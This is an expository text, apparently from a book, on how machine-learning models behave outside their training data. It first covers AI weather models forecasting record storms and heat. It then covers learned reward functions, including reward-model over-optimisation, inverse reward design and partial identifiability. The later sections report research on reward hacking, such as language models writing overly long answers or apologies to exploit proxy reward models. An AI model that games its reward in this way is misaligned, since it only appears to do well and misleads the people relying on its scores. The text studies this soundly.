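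### FourCastNet without strong storms

Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. Forecasters grade the strongest ones from Category 1 to Category 5. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of a model called FourCastNet, then tested it on even stronger ones. FourCastNet predicts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps and takes less compute to train than newer models.

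Sun and colleagues made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. Each training example starts from a snapshot of the whole globe. In ERA5, a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to a storm of Category 3 or above, and removing every snapshot with such a pressure cut the data by a quarter. The researchers trained FourCastNet five times on each set, with different random starting weights each time. They then tested the 25 networks on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they counted as Category 5.

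| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong tropical storms | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms | Much too weak |
| Strong storms in the western Pacific | In that ocean, between the complete set and the set without strong storms |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | In that ocean, between the complete set and the set without strong storms |

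The random removal shows that having less data did not cause the failure. All versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather. The version trained without strong storms also did as well on Category 1 and 2 storms as the version trained on all the data, and predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well. The usual accuracy scores therefore did not reveal the problem.

Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, shows how large the error could be. When the training data included strong storms, almost every forecast had Lee's pressure fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When the data excluded them, every forecast had Lee weaken at first and then slowly strengthen, and for all five days the pressure stayed above 980 hPa, which is a Category 3 storm on the experiment's scale.

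The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the real storm crossed 988 hPa, the version trained without strong storms kept up with the real storm for roughly the first day. Intensification then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began a day after the crossing, the starting state was already outside the training range, and the predicted storm weakened while the real one grew. Image classifiers' outputs also moved back towards familiar values on unfamiliar inputs, but they approached a constant set by the training labels, while these forecasts settled near the edge of the training range. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

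### Strong storms in other places

The training data for the version without strong tropical storms still included many pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. These examples did not help, because those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. The relation between pressure and wind also differs. Wind speed in the tropics rises clearly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but very low pressure at higher latitudes often comes with light wind. The training data therefore included pressures as low as 965 hPa, but not in the tropics.

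Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and the version trained without strong North Atlantic storms did the same for the North Atlantic. Many of these forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they were about as good as those of the fully trained version. The western Pacific test is the harder of the two, because that ocean accounted for about 51% of what the researchers removed for the version without any strong storms, and the North Atlantic for only about 9%. The result surprised Sun and colleagues. The inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

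Sun and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy *gradient-wind balance*:

g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the centre and a latitude of 20 degrees, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the pressure surface to slope by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. Doubling the wind speed requires almost four times the slope, so a model that scales up weak storms in proportion will get the relation wrong in strong ones.

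The ERA5 storms satisfied the balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not FourCastNet had been trained on strong storms. The model could therefore forecast strong storms fairly well without satisfying the balance, provided its training data included similar storms. For this reason, Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the balance would be enough to fix the forecasts of unseen storms.

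### Dubai's rain in April 2024

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai Airport, as much as normally falls there in a year and a half. In ERA5, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a square 100 km wide peaked at 60 mm. The highest value for the same area between 1979 and 2021 was 33 mm.

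*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines two AI models' forecasts of this storm. GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead, either of which would have been a record. FuXi predicted the right time and place, but its five-day forecast peaked at only about 25 mm.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could forecast such an event. They use *extrapolation* to mean learning from weaker storms in the same place, and *translocation* to mean learning from equally strong or stronger storms of the same type elsewhere. During the training years, storms like the one in Dubai had brought up to 126 mm in 12 hours to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Neither the northward wind nor the humidity around Dubai was unprecedented by itself. Their combination, which carried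 an exceptional amount of moisture north, was new there but had occurred elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues therefore attribute GraphCast's success to translocation. To support this, they calculated how much a small change in each input would alter the predicted rain in Dubai six hours later. Inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some effect. This shows which inputs the forecast depends on, but not which training storms shaped the network. GraphCast also applies the same small networks at every location, so it could transfer a rule from one region to another without using distant inputs. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would test the explanation directly, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive. Their best evidence is the FourCastNet experiment, in which training on strong storms in one ocean improved forecasts in another.

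Five similar storms from 2020 to 2023 brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, which is rare but below the 126 mm in the training data. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for these storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. If a model predicts too little rain even within its training range, a low forecast beyond that range does not by itself show that the model failed to extrapolate.

Part of the cause is that both models smooth out small-scale detail, and heavy rain is concentrated in small areas. FuXi's one-day-ahead forecast for Dubai peaked at 44 mm, above the local maximum of 33 mm in its training data. The same network had predicted much less four days earlier, so the lack of local examples cannot fully explain that earlier forecast.

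### Records for one place and month

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a much larger test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at every land location outside Antarctica, then collected all the cases in 2018 and 2020 that went beyond them. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can count many times because it covers many locations.

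Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were usually more accurate across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forecasts behave as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme local value in the training data.

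But a local record can be within the training range of a global model. A January day can set a local heat record for the month and still be colder than an ordinary July day there, and its temperature has occurred many times in other places. The version of GraphCast used for 2020 was also trained on data up to 2019, so its training data may have included some values above the 1979–2017 records for the same place and month. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) likewise warns that an event can be unprecedented at one location but not in the training sample as a whole.

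The cyclone and Dubai studies suggest that a better test is whether the same combination of conditions occurred anywhere in the training data. By that test, Dubai's storm was inside GraphCast's training range and Hurricane Lee was outside the range of the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms, though no single variable would show either. Zhang and colleagues did not apply this test to their records, which probably include both weather that had occurred elsewhere in the training data and weather that had not occurred anywhere in it.

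### Forecasting the average

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison with HRES is unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast, and GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the *conditional mean*, the average of the possible outcomes given the current state of the atmosphere. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30, 34 or 38°C, the best forecast is 34°C. If the old record is 36°C, the model won't predict a new one, even though the chance of one is one in three. Pangu-Weather and FuXi are trained to minimise absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median, also 34°C here. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which may include the extreme.

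Forecasting the conditional mean can also produce errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken. Suppose a day's departure from the average temperature is the sum of a predictable part with a standard deviation of 4°C and an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 2°C, both normally distributed and independent. A perfect forecast of the mean gives the predictable part, which has 16/20 of the total variance. On days that turn out 10°C above average, the forecast is therefore 8°C above average on average, or 2°C too low. On days 15°C above average, it is 3°C too low. The error grows by 0.2°C for each extra degree, although nothing caps the forecast. If the forecast were capped at the old record, the error would grow by 1°C for each extra degree. The linear growth that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with either a cap or a forecast of the mean, and only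 the rate of growth could help to tell them apart.

Averaging also mutes extremes in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Besides HRES, the centre runs an *ensemble* of 50 simulations from slightly different starting states. When Wessel and colleagues looked at record heat, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble's average in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error.

However, squared-error training does not seem to explain all of the results. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting cases by their outcome favours models that predict extremes too often, so they repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES was still more accurate. A perfect forecast of the conditional mean would have a lower squared error than HRES on these cases, because they were selected using only what was known in advance. The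 gap between HRES and the AI models was also largest at short lead times, when the weather is most predictable and forecasting the mean should underestimate records least. Squared-error training also does not explain the results of the comparison between versions of FourCastNet, which all used the same loss.

### Many forecasts instead of one

Probabilistic AI models produce an ensemble of possible outcomes instead of an average. WeatherNext 2 uses the same kind of loss as engression, a loss that rewards outputs that are close to the observed one and spread out from each other. GenCast starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a possible state of the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues expected such models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because the models learn from the same historical data.

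Wessel and colleagues tested this on heat over land in 2022, comparing the operational versions of both models with ECMWF's ensemble before and after a standard statistical correction for local biases. The *Brier score* in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 otherwise. The scores and ratios are for forecasts three days ahead.

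| Forecast | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| The same, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The first column shows how often even the hottest forecast in the ensemble was too cool. On this measure, the simple correction made the physics-based ensemble as good as the AI models, so local bias and too little spread caused much of its disadvantage. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, while the AI models predicted about the right number and had better Brier scores.

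The ranking depends on which data count as the truth. The table uses ECMWF's operational analysis, which is its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. It contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. The AI models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by less. At those stations, 50–52% of records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, while 62–63% exceeded every member of the physics-based one.

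Wessel and colleagues conclude that any limits on extrapolation do not currently make AI models' probabilistic forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. They do not claim that the models can extrapolate, and other researchers still disagree about whether they can. *Beyond the record* (2026) also challenges the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes, while *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) lists unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation of AI weather models.

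### A test on 178 cyclones

Temperature varies smoothly over large areas, so a model that forecasts record heat well may not forecast cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 storms, it used GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2.

FGN and GenCast both predicted the storms' locations better than the physics-based ensemble did. FGN assigned a higher probability than the ensemble to the observed positions for about 90% of the 41 storms in this comparison, and GenCast for 78%. The advantage held in every storm category, including the strongest. For the earlier storms, Chalumeau and colleagues used FourCastNet 3 and a version of GenCast, both trained only on ERA5, and found a smaller advantage. FourCastNet 3's location forecasts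 became steadily worse as the storm category rose, but the physics-based ensemble's did not.

Peak winds were still too weak in the forecasts of both GenCast and FGN up to intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis on average. Squared-error training cannot be the reason, because neither model uses it to produce a single average forecast. Chalumeau and colleagues also took the strongest wind in each member before averaging, so disagreement about the storm's position could not have lowered the average peak. They included only storms that had reached hurricane strength and began the forecasts before anyone could know the storms would do so. This selection may have contributed, but the physics-based ensemble was tested on the same storms.

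Another possible cause is the training data, because ERA5 has weaker cyclone winds than the operational analysis. GenCast and FGN trained first on ERA5 and then on the operational analysis, yet the range of intensities they predicted remained close to ERA5's. If ERA5 is the cause, the models accurately learned winds that were too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the similarity to ERA5 does not prove that it is the cause.

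Storms with lower pressure also had stronger winds in the forecasts, much as in the operational analysis. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analysis. This is a weaker test than gradient-wind balance, because halving every wind speed would break the balance but leave the rank correlation unchanged.

The study supports Wessel and colleagues on overall forecast quality and Zhang and colleagues on intensity. It cannot show whether AI models extrapolate, because nobody removed any storms from the training data, and ERA5 contains Category 5 cyclones. The FourCastNet experiment is more direct evidence on that question, but it covers only one older model and one type of storm.

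### Creating the missing storms

A similar removal experiment with rainfall had a more encouraging result. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. Its developers removed the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the initial rainfall of each removed storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, StormGen generated many storms beyond the boundary that separated the removed storms from the rest. This is easier than forecasting Hurricane Lee, because the instruction already indicated that the storm would be extreme. A storm can also cross the boundary by combining a duration and an intensity that each occur separately in the training data.

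One remedy for forecasting models is to add strong storms to the training data. Giving rare storms more weight in the loss cannot help if the data contain none. Physics-based models can simulate them, but running a simulation until a very rare event appears takes a great deal of computing.

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to speed up this search. They trained it on 100 years of weather from PlaSim, a relatively simple physics-based climate model. They then ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel and regularly used the AI model to predict which ones were heading for a heatwave. Their algorithm duplicated the promising simulations, ended others and tracked the probabilities. Its estimates of how often extreme heatwaves occur were accurate up to events expected once in 50,000 years. For the rarest events,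 it was up to about 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation. For events expected about once in 10,000 years, extreme value theory applied to 400 simulated years gave uncertainty ranges up to four times as wide as the algorithm's.

On its own, the AI model misestimated the frequency of even those heatwaves expected once a decade. It could still guide the search because it only had to rank the simulations, while PlaSim's equations simulated the heatwaves. Lancelin and colleagues suggest using such simulated extremes to train future AI models. This may be harder for cyclones, since Sun and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to insert an artificial cyclone into a realistic global snapshot without causing unphysical forecasts.

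## A learned reward function used outside its data

An agent uses a learned reward function to decide what to do, so the function affects which inputs it receives later. This differs from a weather forecast, which has no effect on which storms occur.

A *reward function* gives each situation or action a number, and the agent tries to make the total large. Nobody can write down a good one for a task such as answering questions helpfully, so developers often train a *reward model* on people's judgements. Typically, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The model gives the answers scores R₁ and R₂, and training adjusts the scores so that

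P(the person prefers answer 1) = 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

fits the choices. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points to 88%.

So far this is ordinary supervised learning, but the agent then searches for inputs with high scores. An input can score highly because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the search finds both kinds. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as optimisation changing where the reward model has to extrapolate.

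### A search that finds the largest error

Suppose an agent chooses an action x between 0 and 20, and the true reward is x − x²/20. The best action is 10, which earns 5. The reward model is the straight line with the smallest average squared error on actions between 0 and 4, which is 0.8x + 0.13. It is never wrong by more than 0.14 in that range, so testing it on new actions between 0 and 4 would show only small errors.

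The line keeps rising, so the agent picks x = 20, where the predicted reward is 16.1 and the true reward is 0. This is the largest error for any action between 0 and 20. For an action chosen at random from that range, the line would be too high by 4.8 on average.

The next table shows what happens if something limits how far the agent can go.

| Actions available | Agent's choice | Predicted reward | True reward |
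|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0 to 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 0 to 12 | 12 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| 0 to 16 | 16 | 12.9 | 3.2 |
| 0 to 20 | 20 | 16.1 | 0 |

Extrapolating helps at first because the true reward keeps rising for a while beyond 4. The predicted reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show where the true reward starts to fall.

The reward model's inductive bias determines where the agent ends up. A nearest-neighbour model predicts 3.2 for every action beyond 4, so the agent gains nothing by going further. The predictions of a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero return to zero away from the data, which keeps the agent nearby. A learner that fits a quadratic would find x = 10 from three exact examples.

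### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

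One way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. A larger n means a wider search. To measure how far the search has moved from the original model, Gao and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL = average of log(new probability of an answer / old probability),

where the average is over answers from the new procedure. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

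gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This is the same shape as the true reward in the example, x(1 − x/20). The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at d = α/β. The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show how slowly d grows with n.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
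| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, the formula was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from the original for the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

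Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers outside the proxy's training range. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, and the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers with a proxy score 4 points above average then have gold scores 2 points above average, on average, so a higher proxy score still predicts a higher gold score.

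Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The gold model is a network too, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. The formula implies that the gold score eventually falls without limit, which is an extrapolation beyond n = 60,000.

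### Later work on language models

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern of over-optimisation in these methods, measured by GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold score. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

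The errors that the search finds can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall in true reward inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n sampling. This pattern can't be inevitable for every reward model, because with independent normal noise the true reward keeps rising. The paper proposes hedging, which means searching less hard when a high score may be misleading.

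Improving a reward model's accuracy on ordinary tests does not reliably fix the problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before giving a verdict with others that give only the verdict. The reasoning models did better on a fixed set of answers, but they usually did worse when a language model was trained against them. Partly trained reward models sometimes worked better than fully trained ones. Larger reward models did help, even when they were larger than the language model being trained. As with the BERT runs and the long sums, a test inside the training range did not show which models would work outside it.

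Training the reward function on more comparisons raises the peak gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak score grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992. On either curve, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of comparisons.

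It is still unclear whether larger language models over-optimise more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. More capable agents often exploit faulty reward functions, but a language model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Gao and colleagues found that size made little difference, though they tested only two sizes.

One response is *iterated* training, which collects new judgements in the region that optimisation has reached. People compare answers from the latest language model, developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons, and optimisation starts again. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that splitting a distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k.

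Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Each round adds new correct answers, which the small transformers did not have when they extended their range in steps by training on their own answers to longer and longer sums.

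### A new agent with an old reward model

In many experiments, the agent and the reward model learn together. The agent acts, a labeller compares pieces of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent improves. If the agent then behaves well, one might conclude that the reward model is right.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, checked this by freezing the reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated two-legged runner, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first agent trained during reward learning, up to 8 million steps. When the first agent trained longer, it performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model performed worse.

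McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained first agent supplies comparisons almost entirely between good runs. The reward model has therefore seen little of the flailing a new agent starts with, or of the behaviour between that and running well. The first agent had also left the training range, but by performing better than the early data. They did not see this effect of longer training in their simpler grid tasks.

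One of those grid tasks has two rooms connected by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely leaves that room, so the data hardly constrain the reward model's values for the outer one. Single networks gave some places there a very high reward by accident, and some new agents went to those places and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks removed the problem, because an accidental peak in one network is usually absent from the others. All the new agents then did at least as well as the first ones. Averaging made little difference to the first agents, so watching only them would not have shown that it helps.

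A reward model can also fit its training data without capturing the true reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes one that learned from an expert's moves in a grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The learned function fitted those moves, but in a changed grid with an object that destroys the goal, an agent following it would go to that object and earn a true reward of 0.

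More recent results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new agents trained on repaired reward functions did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic, blood glucose control and a pandemic. But performance on the glucose task deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

### Inverse reward design

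Averaging several networks makes accidental peaks less likely. A more deliberate approach is to work out what the reward function leaves undetermined and have the agent avoid it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to reward functions that a person writes.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with only the target, dirt and grass in mind. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered. Her function happens to give lava no penalty, so a robot that takes the function literally drives through it.

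Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat her function as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she tends to choose functions that produce good results in the environment she had in mind:

P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

Here w̃ lists the weights she wrote for each kind of terrain, and w* lists the weights that express what she wants. φ̃ lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses in the training environment if it follows w̃, and β measures her skill as a designer. That environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and the lava weight drops out of the formula. Seeing her function therefore doesn't change the probability of any lava weight.

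Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, all equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises the expected reward still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the candidate reward functions, here the one with a lava weight of −10, so it goes round.

This caution also depends on which weights the robot considers. If it had considered only weights from 0 to 10, the worst case would be 0 and it would drive through. Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which action looks safest. Setting that point at the average features of the training environment worked best in the paper's tests.

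The test maps were grids with 5% lava, and the experimenters counted how many runs touched it. The cautious robot touched lava in fewer runs than the literal one. When two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings on a new kind of cell, the cautious robot chose the target on which both sensors agreed.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method worked about as well when the reward was a linear function of these measurements. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could not abstain, so it had to give lava one of these three labels, and sometimes it labelled lava as "target".

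### Plants, cacti and unknown plants

In the lava example, the safe choice was to avoid anything new. That rule would be useless for a household robot that gets feedback only while its owner is at home, because the robot would have to stop working whenever the owner left. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) studies such cases. A *Markov decision process* is the standard way to describe an agent's task in terms of situations, actions and rewards. In a *monitored* one, all the rewards count toward the agent's goal, but the agent observes only some of them.

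In one experiment, a robot watered plants in a room divided into a grid. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It observed rewards only in the left half of the room. Data from that half can't show whether plants on the right need water, so the formal theory classes the task as unsolvable. A neural network trained on those rewards still gave sensible values on the right, and the robot did about equally well in both halves. This worked because the network treated plants the same way wherever they stood, which was correct in this room.

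The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one loses the robot 1 point. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The network received a different code for cacti, but none of its training examples showed that the difference mattered.

In the last experiment, the left half contained both plants and cacti, and the right half also had plants of unknown kinds. Each kind has a code of three numbers: 110 for ordinary plants, 011 for cacti and 000 for bare floor. A linear rule shows what a simple bias would predict for the unknown codes. The rule starts at −0.2 and adds a weight for each 1 in the code. The smallest weights that give 1 for plants and −1 for cacti are about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93. The table compares this rule with the robot's behaviour.

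| Unknown plant | Reward under the linear rule | Waterings per episode | Waterings by the most cautious robot, relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 4.01 | 0.19 |
| 111 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 010 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 101 | −0.07 | 0 | – |
| 001 | −1.13 | 0 | – |

The robot used a convolutional network but still ranked the unknown plants much as the linear rule does. It watered ordinary plants in the left half 3.28 times per episode, and kind 100 more often. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated kind 100 as a "super-plant" because it is the exact opposite of a cactus. How often the robot watered kind 100 depended heavily on the random seed, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02 times per episode.

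The cautious robot used 500 reward models trained from different starting weights. At each planning step, the method drew ten of these models and improved the robot's behaviour on the one where it was currently doing worst. This robot watered kind 100 about a fifth as often as the original robot did, and ordinary plants slightly more often. A milder version, which averaged the worst five of the ten models, gave almost the same results for both. The planning method also differed from the original robot's, so caution may not account for the whole change.

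This kind of caution, like a vote among networks, would not have saved the cacti in the earlier experiment if all 500 reward models had been wrong about them in the same way.

### What caution costs

The robot had no data on whether the unknown plants needed water, so if they did, the cautious robot let them dry out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their own method has the same problem, since a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that a robot will have to ask its designer about such cases.

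In the straight-line example, an agent that never leaves the data picks x = 4 and earns 3.2 out of a possible 5. It loses 1.8 points, compared with 5 for an unrestricted agent, but a learner that fits straight lines cannot work out from the data between 0 and 4 how much further it could safely have gone.

Developers of language models face a similar choice, and they often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *PIRA* (2025) says that constraints of this kind limit the exploitation of reward models but often leave part of the language model's potential unused. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original language model in each round was robust but limited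 how far optimisation could go, while runs from the other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

### What unlimited data leave open

All these reward models had limited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what would remain uncertain with unlimited data. In many cases, several reward functions would still fit equally well, whether the data are an expert's actions or comparisons between courses of action. The reward function is then only *partially identifiable*.

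This is often harmless. Suppose each situation s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the *discount*, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. If a room has a potential of 100, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9, entering the room adds 90. Leaving one step later subtracts 100, which is worth 90 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel. Behaviour can't reveal these additions, but they also don't change which behaviour is best.

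The additions do matter to an agent with a different discount. At a discount of 0.95, leaving the room subtracts 95 points and the visit loses 5 overall, while at 0.85 the visit gains 5. With larger potentials, the additions can outweigh the real rewards.

A change in the environment can have the same effect. Suppose pressing a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in either room. A rival reward function gives −1,000 for A and 1,002 for B. The average is still 1, so both functions make pressing better than waiting for a reward of 0, and a person's choices between pressing and waiting cannot show which function is true. If the probability of A rises to 51%, pressing is still worth 1 under the true function but about −19 under the rival.

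*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this problem is general. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, which requires a model of how people choose. A common model assumes that people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. If that model is correct, unlimited data determine how the reward function ranks every way of behaving in the same environment. If the person instead always acts optimally, even unlimited data determine only the best behaviour and generally not the ranking of the rest.

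The guarantee no longer holds if the discount, or what any one action leads to, changes even slightly. Some reward function that fits all the data is then as far from the true one as the distance measure allows. For changes to the discount, the only exception is an environment where actions make no difference. The theorems concern the worst case. A learner that prefers small or simple rewards would not choose −1,000 and 1,002, but that preference is an inductive bias that does not come from the data.

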